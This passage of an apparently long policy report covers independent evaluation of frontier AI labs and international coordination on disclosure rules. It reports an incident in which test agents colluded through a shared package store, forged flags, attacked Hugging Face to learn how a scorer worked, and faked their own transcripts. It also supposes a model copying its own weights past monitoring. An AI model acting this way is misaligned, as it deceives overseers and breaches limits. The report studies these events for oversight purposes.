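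In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, the flag, as proof. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

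Within hours of setting up this message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, although the attack was first reported as an attempt to steal answers. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on this check, so the flags the agents already had would have passed.

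The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, largely to help the group. Some also tampered with the records of their own actions, so that a transcript showed one command while a different one ran. The investigators found this tampering in about 7% of transcripts, and every instance was a small, obvious trial. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people.

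### What the terms allowed the investigators to establish

OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice and gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators revised the report substantially each time. Until the third visit, for example, they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, when it was the name of an agent. The report would have been much worse if they had had only the first two days, and only OpenAI could decide whether to give them more time.

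The findings about what happened on the message board are the most solid. To check that they had the right transcripts, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity. This check would have revealed a careless selection of transcripts but not deliberate concealment by OpenAI, because the company also supplied the messages. Nothing suggests that it held any back.

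The investigators could not query the main model, an unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had locked its own researchers out too, a sensible precaution after a break-in. As a result, the investigators could not rerun the model with, for example, a solvable task or a stricter warning to see what changed, and they could describe the agents' behaviour much better than they could explain it. OpenAI also redacted some context about how the model was trained and used, which might have helped explain the behaviour.

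The August investigation did not cover safeguards, planned fixes or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. It also excluded the message boards that agents had used during training since May, and the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after the period under review. OpenAI covered more of this in a 37-page report that it published the same day, according to Fortune (2026), but the investigators had not seen that report. There was therefore no independent assessment in the August investigation of whether OpenAI should have noticed the problem sooner or has since fixed it.

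Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read them, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. It made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them. These problems weaken the findings about motives most, because those findings rest partly on the model's summaries of the agents' reasoning.

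OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. The private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public version. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. This arrangement is an improvement on the one in 2025, when METR had to submit its review of OpenAI's methods for testing an open-weight model to the company for approval (METR, 2025).

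METR took no payment, but it admits in a footnote that it depends on good relations with AI companies. It also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. These concerns affected some judgement calls in the drafting and redaction, although METR stands by its conclusions.

### The September offers and the experts' conditions

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly committed to giving independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also supported the idea, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

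The summer's events were a good argument for placing evaluators inside the companies. Apollo Research argues that nobody could have caught the Hugging Face incident by testing a finished model, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

The open letter that the AI Evaluator Forum published on 18 September set out what would make such evaluations credible. Its first signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and the list has since passed 200 names, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Besides the limits on ownership and business ties, they asked companies to:

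- leave editorial control with the evaluators, and never make a reward depend on what they find
- admit several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements
- let evaluators speak directly to the board and publish their methods, findings and terms of access
- protect evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding
- give them the access of highly privileged employees, except to data about customers and other third parties

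David Duvenaud, who signed the letter and used to lead a team at Anthropic that tested models for misalignment, made a similar case for protection and deep access in *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026).

The signatories accepted that companies could redact some material for a limited time to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety. The exception for intellectual property is hard to avoid but the easiest to abuse, because almost anything about how a company trains its models could count.

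### Who decides what evaluators publish

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. But Anthropic and OpenAI privately sought significant control over publication, according to two unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take trade secrets to rivals.

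One proposal was to have employees watch the evaluators at work. That would make theft harder, but an engineer is less likely to admit a mistake with a colleague listening. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If the ban applied only to individuals, an organisation could send different people to each company. Extending it to whole organisations would waste scarce expertise and make each evaluator more dependent on a single company.

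A third person told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the companies consider crucial intellectual property. This problem had already arisen in the August investigation, when OpenAI redacted details of the main model's training.

Until at least 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what outside evaluators could publish, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that the account did not describe all of its work, since evaluators it already knows choose their own methods and decide what to publish. Firms new to Anthropic need its approval for their reports until they know its models better. OpenAI said it was not seeking a veto over entire reports, and that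 it normally removes only confidential details and lets evaluators disclose any large cuts.

The sources were anonymous, but Anthropic's reply confirms part of their story. Even a temporary right to approve reports from new evaluators is hard to reconcile with publication "without editorial control". New firms may well misread unfamiliar data, but Anthropic could correct their errors by commenting on a draft or publishing a response.

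### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

During these talks, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

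OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The statement gave no further details. Korbak said that OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

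Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a fuller account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They write that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, and that Korbak made every effort to follow them as they stood. Balesni was working with other companies to keep models' reasoning readable to humans. He says that board members and executives knew about this and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

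Wang's case did not involve METR. She had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking a story about OpenAI's research to The Information, a technology news site.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the policies and the messages. Both sides could be partly right if OpenAI had confidentiality rules but left staff unsure how they applied to an unprecedented investigation. The episode could make evaluators' work harder, because the METR investigators relied on in-depth conversations with nine OpenAI researchers, and staff may now be more careful about what they tell outsiders. The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would help evaluators and make it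 easier to punish a real leak fairly.

### OpenAI's November pilot

The dismissed researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their departure as an excuse to end its work with METR. OpenAI continued that work, and on 16 November its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four organisations in a pilot.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Time and publication, where known |
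|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks; findings for the company and the public |
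| Goodfire | The internals of models, to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

The details come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo has more time and a broader remit than the August investigators had. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions, and can publish the conditions and limits of its work.

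A much more restrictive rule bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer says that the company switched off a monitor for a week, but no log survives and OpenAI refuses to confirm the claim, Apollo can report the refusal but not what the engineer said. The rule guards against rumour and misunderstanding, but it also gives OpenAI a veto over the publication of facts that only its employees remember.

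NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees, though he praises the choice of evaluators and welcomes the pilot. He says OpenAI presents the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work than independent review, which seems right, since the main readers of Goodfire's findings are the people whose models it examines.

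Anthropic had named Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator in September. Anthropic pays Faculty and said when announcing the arrangement that this was not how it should work, according to the headline of an earlier story linked by Stan.

Neither Faculty nor any of the four organisations in OpenAI's pilot appears to have published findings by early December. Apollo's four months will run into 2027. For now, the August report is the best public evidence of what outsiders can learn by working inside a frontier company.

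### Deep access or independence

Goyal and colleagues describe a range of possible systems. At one end, a few embedded evaluators have deep access. At the other, many outside auditors have less access but more independence. Access and independence conflict partly because companies give sensitive access to people they trust, and they tend to trust people they know.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) documents close ties within the small field of AI evaluation. The AI Evaluator Forum has twelve member organisations, and several share board members, advisers or donors. The head of one member, Guidelight, is a former OpenAI policy adviser. Many of the groups grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement strongly concerned with catastrophic risk from AI.

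*Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) says that METR's ties to Anthropic could make it unacceptable to Anthropic's competitors. Such ties do not show that an evaluator's findings are wrong, and METR's August report was unflattering to OpenAI. But a company could cite the ties to dismiss a poor result.

Bak-Coleman makes the stronger criticism that AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, cannot stop a company from using future access as leverage. METR's footnote about its relations with companies supports this.

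Embedded evaluation borrows from nuclear safety, where government inspectors work full time at power plants. American nuclear inspectors have deep access and are independent of the plant's owner because the regulator employs and assigns them. AI companies, by contrast, choose their embedded evaluators and can decline to invite them back. Copying the nuclear model would require governments to recruit many more people who can understand a frontier training run.

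Until that changes, embedded evaluators can investigate training and internal use, and researchers with no ties to the company can test the finished models. The open letter's signatories also want embedded evaluation to supplement broader outside access, not replace it.

Evaluators' findings must also influence what companies do. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them in public. A claim such as "our monitors cover every internal use of this model" is definite enough for an evaluator to refute. A company could still ignore the result, but it would be harder to do so without public notice.

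### Plans for an industry standards body

With common rules, evaluators would not have to negotiate separately with each company. In July Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. In *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, Gold (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then discussed creating such a body. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that the talks began before Amodei's September essay.

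Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea. David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, dismissed the wider push for oversight as "regulatory capture", according to Olson. Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley argue that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead. An August opinion piece in Fortune (2026) instead supported the FRONTIER Act's independent verification, partly because it would be carried out from outside the companies.

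The worry about capture is a good reason not to let three companies write the rules for their competitors. It is a weaker objection to a body more like FINRA, with independent directors and public oversight. American law requires most stockbrokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and a federal agency must approve its rules. A purely voluntary AI body would have neither requirement, so Meta could decline to join. Olson cites Meta's own Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, as an example of self-regulation with little power.

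### What a contract can secure and what needs a law

If Tarn, the imaginary developer, invited an evaluator to spend four months in its offices, a well-written contract could settle many of the disputed terms, but only as long as Tarn wanted an evaluator.

| Term | What a contract can secure | What needs a law |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Narrow grounds for redaction, a deadline, and the right to describe what Tarn removed | A right to give a regulator the full findings even if Tarn objects |
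| Choice of evaluator | Standards for expertise and conflicts of interest | An authority that can send an evaluator Tarn did not choose |
| Funding | Payment in advance that does not depend on the findings | A compulsory levy on developers, distributed by someone else |
| Access | Named systems, records and staff | Access that Tarn cannot refuse or withdraw |
| Retaliation | A promise not to sue the evaluator | Legal protection for employees who speak to evaluators |

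Contracts can do the most to get findings published. OpenAI's pilot already bars redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable. A better contract would send disputed redactions to a neutral expert with a short deadline, so a company could not win by delaying. The company could still refuse those terms, and the evaluator could do little except decline the work and say why.

Funding is harder because, even if developers voluntarily paid into a common fund run by someone else, a developer that disliked a report could stop contributing. Employees also need more protection than a contract between their employer and an evaluator provides. California's SB 53 protects some staff who warn officials or certain people inside the company, but it does not list disclosures to outside evaluators.

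Contracts can't stop a developer from choosing a lenient evaluator. If one group has just published a harsh report on a rival, Tarn can hire a gentler one, and the group it passed over has no contract to enforce. The FRONTIER Act would only partly solve this, because very large developers would still choose from a list of licensed organisations. European law goes further by letting the European Commission appoint its own experts to examine a model. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on how qualified and independent outside evaluators need to be.

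## 2025–2026: How far countries have coordinated their rules

Governments have coordinated on frontier AI by signing agreements, by testing models and writing standards together, and by copying parts of each other's laws. None of the summit agreements since 2025 requires a developer to disclose anything or give an auditor access. Copying laws has achieved more, but the resulting laws still differ on questions as basic as whether a company must report the theft of a model.

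### Summits and the United Nations

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, which France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Governments could have checked there whether the companies had done so, but the French government preferred to emphasise innovation and investment, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, and none of the companies presented a framework at the summit. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) only notes the earlier promises. Its signatories agreed to "continue the work on AI transparency" but did not specify what the work was or who would do it.

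Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed, including China. The United States and the United Kingdom refused. A British spokesperson told the Financial Times that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The US government reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to warn against "excessive regulation" (DW, 2025). The refusals deprived the public of very little information, because the signatories had not agreed to make companies publish anything.

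A year later, all three countries endorsed the declaration from the next summit, in New Delhi. The text (AI Impact Summit, 2026) lists 87 countries, the European Union and a UN fund for agriculture as endorsers. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never mentions transparency, incidents or audits. Its passage on security recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". That wording and the references to national sovereignty probably made it easier for the United States to endorse. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

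Companies at the summit also made two voluntary commitments, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026). They agreed to share evidence about how people use AI, to help governments understand its effects on jobs and productivity, and to help develop tests in under-represented languages. Better tests in Swahili or Tamil could reveal safeguards that work only in English. But neither commitment requires a company to report what it finds about dangerous capabilities.

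The United Nations brings together more countries than any summit. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The United Nations lists transparency, accountability and human oversight among the Dialogue's themes, but the Dialogue is a forum for discussion and cannot impose duties.

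*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance received more than 1,500 written submissions before the event. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The governments' choice is understandable, since a country with few data centres and no frontier developer may gain more from computing power and training than from reading a company's safety plan. The co-chairs' four areas of emerging agreement, reproduced in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, were the promise of AI, the divide between rich and poor countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. They did not include disclosure by developers or outside audits.

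Costa Rica's delegate made one of the more practical proposals, asking countries to agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports before the next session, according to a United Nations transcript. Countries would then work towards recognising each other's tests, audits and certificates. The next session is in New York in May 2027 and is the last the General Assembly has authorised so far.

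The UN also has a 40-member scientific panel, co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. In its first report, presented in Geneva, the panel warns that by the time evidence about a risk is clear, it may be too late to act. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the panel's evidence. Leaving them out should help governments with opposing policies accept the same findings, but diplomats still have to decide what developers should disclose.

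One binding treaty exists, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. Countries that ratify it must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. It sets general duties for governments but does not specify what frontier developers must publish or when they must admit an auditor.

### Britain's proposed compact

On 30 November 2026 the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails". Under two of them, developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents, and independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The other two are human control over AI and public confidence that people use it for good.

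This addresses transparency and independent review much more directly than anything in the Paris or New Delhi texts. But it is still a proposal, and no other country had publicly joined it when Burnham announced it. The announcement doesn't specify how quickly developers should report incidents, what would count as one, or who would choose the experts. The UK's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December.

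Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. Britain would then be asking other countries to support duties that it does not impose itself. The case for waiting is that most frontier developers are American and Britain alone has limited influence over them, as Anthropic showed when it declined to submit its latest model to the institute in September. But California and the EU legislated without an international agreement, and the largest companies changed their documents to comply. Britain could require incident reports from companies that sell models there while it negotiates a broader agreement.

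The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, so an agreement there would cover nearly all frontier developers. But the G20 normally works by consensus, so any of the three could weaken the text.

### A common questionnaire

Officials and researchers have made more progress on technical work, partly because it commits nobody to a law. The OECD's reporting framework is the main attempt to get developers in different countries to answer the same questions. The OECD uses it to monitor how developers apply the code of conduct the G7 issued in 2023. The original questionnaire, *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, asks how an organisation classifies risks and how it tests whether a model is ready to move beyond development. It also includes a yes-or-no question about whether the organisation uses incident reports to identify risks.

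Participation in the Hiroshima reporting framework is voluntary, and the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* estimates that the form takes three to four hours to complete. A model report under the EU code, by contrast, must include every test result that bears on systemic risk. The OECD form can show that a company has a process for testing its models, but not whether the process works.

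The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the first 20 reports, though the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* counts 25 in the first round. Larger technology firms tended to focus on risks to society as a whole and had more advanced tests. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclosed information largely through contracts, which the public can't read. Several participants said writing the report had improved communication between their technical, legal and executive staff.

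The OECD concedes that readers cannot always compare the reports, because the respondents ranged from frontier developers to small teams working on regional language models. The participants also strongly objected to being ranked, arguing that it could penalise honesty and deter companies from taking part. The objection is reasonable, because if nobody verifies the answers, a company that admits a weakness will look worse than one that hides it. This is also a reason to verify the answers. Even without a ranking, readers could compare specific facts, such as how long outside evaluators had access to a model.

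In May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a simpler version with separate questions for companies that build models, build applications or use them. More than 50 organisations promised to complete it, including Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, as well as a preparatory school and the Paris transport operator. Wider participation may spread good habits, but it does little to reveal what the few frontier developers know. G7 leaders did not mention the process in the texts they adopted at their June summit, according to Tanner and colleagues.

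### Joint tests, scientific reports and standards

Several governments have institutes that test AI models, and since 2024 these institutes have worked together in a network. Originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, it is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI (2026) does not list China among the network's ten members, which are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

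Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led a joint test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). A later exercise covered AI agents, which act on a user's behalf and can do damage without writing anything harmful. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes tests for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. Neither account lists the United States among the participants.

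UK AISI says these exercises aim to refine best practices for testing. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published some of these practices in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, which includes advice on running evaluations, tracking results and finding faults in the tests. This groundwork is valuable because, if Singapore and Canada test the same model differently and get different scores, neither can tell whether the model or the test caused the difference. However, the exercises do not certify models, and a good result in one country has no legal effect in another.

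The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, gives them a shared account of the evidence. Bengio led the first edition, which appeared shortly before the Paris summit. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in a private meeting of officials and experts in July 2026 thought this report and the UN panel's had brought international forums closer to agreement on the main risks. Both reports identify gaps in how risks are measured and reduced before release. Participants also noted that the safety report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law. Regulators need to agree on the risks before they can compare companies' filings, though it is harder to agree on what companies must disclose about those risks.

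Technical standards could eventually turn this shared knowledge into requirements that an auditor can check. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how organisations should manage AI, and companies can be certified as following it. However, it applies to almost any organisation that builds or uses AI and does not specify when a model becomes too dangerous to release. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC approved the first standard from their joint AI committee in the summer of 2026.

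### Who has to publish, and who has to report

The clearest copying is in the United States, where New York and Illinois took most of their text from California. Singer and colleagues expect other governments to face many of the same choices, because they will want assurance that models have been properly tested and reports of serious harm within their borders. So far, the main Asian laws only partly resemble California's.

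South Korea comes closest. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and the act's decree uses the same compute threshold as the American states, 10^26 operations, along with other conditions. Developers of qualifying systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They must send the results to the science ministry but do not have to publish them. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and a developer that neglects these duties can be fined only after ignoring an order to correct the problem. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

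Under Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate harmful uses of AI and offer guidance, but the act contains no penalties. Japan's preference for voluntary reporting is consistent with the G7's Hiroshima process, which it started during its presidency in 2023.

China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, impose stricter requirements before release than European or American law. A company that offers the public a service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. In practice, it needs their acceptance before it can launch. Much of the assessment concerns the service's possible outputs, including political content, and the company files it with the state. Another rule, from September 2025, requires labels on AI-generated content.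 None of these rules requires a developer to publish a plan for catastrophic risks.

| | What developers must publish | What they must give the state | What happens if they refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | A summary of training content; for code signatories, short versions of safety documents where necessary | Model reports and serious incidents | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
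| California, New York, Illinois | Frameworks and transparency reports; in Illinois, an audit summary too | Critical safety incidents and summaries of internal risk | Fines of up to $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeats in New York and Illinois |
| South Korea | Notices and labels for generative AI | Results of safety work on the largest systems | Correction orders, then fines of up to 30 million won |
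| Japan | No frontier safety documents | Cooperation with official inquiries | No fine under the act |
| China | Labels on AI-generated content | Security assessments and registration | Officials can stop the service |
| United Kingdom | No frontier safety documents | Nothing specific to frontier models; testing is voluntary | No frontier AI penalty |

The American state laws are unusual in how much they make developers publish. Elsewhere, most of the important safety information goes to officials or stays inside the company. More meetings may not remove this difference, because a government that wants journalists and researchers to help scrutinise companies needs public documents, while one that trusts its own officials can get franker documents in private.

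### A theft that hurts nobody

Suppose that Tarn, the imaginary developer, discovers on 1 March 2027 that thieves have copied the weights of its newest model. Tarn sells the model in Europe and the United States, has signed the EU code, and counts as a large frontier developer under the state laws. Nobody has used the stolen copy yet.

Tarn signed the EU code, which treats the theft as a serious cybersecurity breach, so it must report the theft to the AI Office by 6 March. The AI Act's own definition of a serious incident lists harm to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property and the environment, but not theft. A developer that had refused to sign could therefore argue that it had nothing to report until the theft caused such harm. The AI Office would probably reply that staying silent about stolen weights is not an adequate alternative to following the code.

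California would not require a report until the theft had led to death or injury. On a plain reading, SB 53's 24-hour rule for imminent danger applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. New York uses the same definition of an incident. METR flags the main points where Illinois's law goes further than California's, and on incidents it mentions a faster deadline but no broader definition, so Tarn would probably not have to report the theft to Illinois yet.

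| Rules | Does the theft count on its own? | Who receives the report | Deadline for an event that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Yes | AI Office | 5 days for a cybersecurity breach |
| California, SB 53 | No | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Probably not | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours |

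Now suppose that on 10 June someone uses the stolen model to attack a hospital, a patient dies, and Tarn learns of the connection the same day. Tarn must report to New York and Illinois by 13 June, to the AI Office about the death by 20 June, and to California by 25 June. New York would receive official word of the stolen model 14 weeks after Brussels, too late for a warning to help the hospital.

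The answer also changes if the model itself, rather than thieves, copied its weights elsewhere by deceiving Tarn's monitoring. All three state laws could then require a report before anyone was hurt, provided the escape showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The European deadline would still be five days.

Tarn could warn the states voluntarily, but the EU code does not require the AI Office to pass the report on to them, and none of the four sets of rules requires Tarn to announce the theft to the public. Participants in the July meeting said New York and California had coordinated on how to define AI incidents. Coordination has made reports easier to compare, but in this case it also led one state to copy a gap in the other's rules.

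### Can one set of documents satisfy everyone?

A company like Tarn could reuse most of its work across jurisdictions. European and American rules both require it to explain how it assesses the risks of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, how it protects model weights, and who is responsible internally. Tarn could write one core document and add a section on harmful manipulation for Europe. It could send the AI Office the full test results, publish a shorter version for the American states, and draw on the same assessment for South Korea. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework already seems to serve both Europe and California.

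Different deadlines and compute thresholds prevent complete overlap, and some models need a European report but no American one.

The same sentence in a company's document has different legal consequences in Europe and California. The European regulator wants measurable risk tiers, but California can penalise Tarn for breaking a precise promise. Tarn therefore has a reason to give the European regulator a precise, confidential document and publish a vague one for California. The two regulators could prevent this by comparing the versions, if their confidentiality rules allowed it.

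If regulators all received identical documents, each would still make its own decision. Even Illinois, which can accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own, has no such provision for European law. Recognising foreign reviews would spare companies duplicate paperwork and let small countries benefit from tests they could not afford, but it would also tempt developers to seek approval from the most lenient regulator. Separate reviews also have some value, because one team may notice what another missed.

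To rely on another country's review of a model, a government would at least need to know how the review was done. The US government has kept its framework for pre-release reviews secret, so other countries have no sound basis for recognising its reviews.

### Rivalry with China and American objections

The UN panel estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, so an agreement without them would leave out about 90% of that computing power. Their rivalry has not stopped them from supporting general principles. China signed the Paris statement, and both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Rivalry would be a much bigger obstacle to an agreement that required them to share information about models each considers vital to its security.

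China and the United States are each building their own groups. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries have signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Participants in the July meeting noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and they saw more display than clear commitment. The American initiative, Pax Silica, has 24 signatories and concentrates on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI. Neither group seems designed to make developers disclose risks. A Chinese research institute has also invited organisations worldwide to pool their tests and benchmarks. This could help if its methods match those of the existing network, but otherwise companies may face two incompatible sets of tests.

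American objections to foreign rules are a separate obstacle to coordination. In Paris, Vance criticised European laws on online content and data protection as burdens on American companies and warned that hasty legislation could kill AI. At the UN Dialogue, a senior White House adviser emphasised adoption and economic growth. The administration also opposes state laws that regulate AI developers, so it objects partly to regulation itself, not only to foreign regulation.

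These objections have done more to limit treaties than to limit companies' duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon all signed the EU code while their government was lobbying against it, because they want to sell in Europe. A government with a large market can require disclosure without Washington's agreement, but it cannot easily make an American company share what it learns with Britain or Kenya. Smaller countries have less leverage. After the US government held back Anthropic's Fable 5, many members of Pax Silica wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American models. Governments worried about losing access may hesitate to demand more from the companies that make those models.

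Participants in the July meeting doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on a narrow issue, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models. Such cooperation seems a more realistic start than a general treaty. Once a model's weights are public, criminals in any country can use them, so each government has a selfish reason to want a quick warning from the other. The two countries would still need to define an incident, and California and the EU have not yet agreed on a definition for stolen weights.
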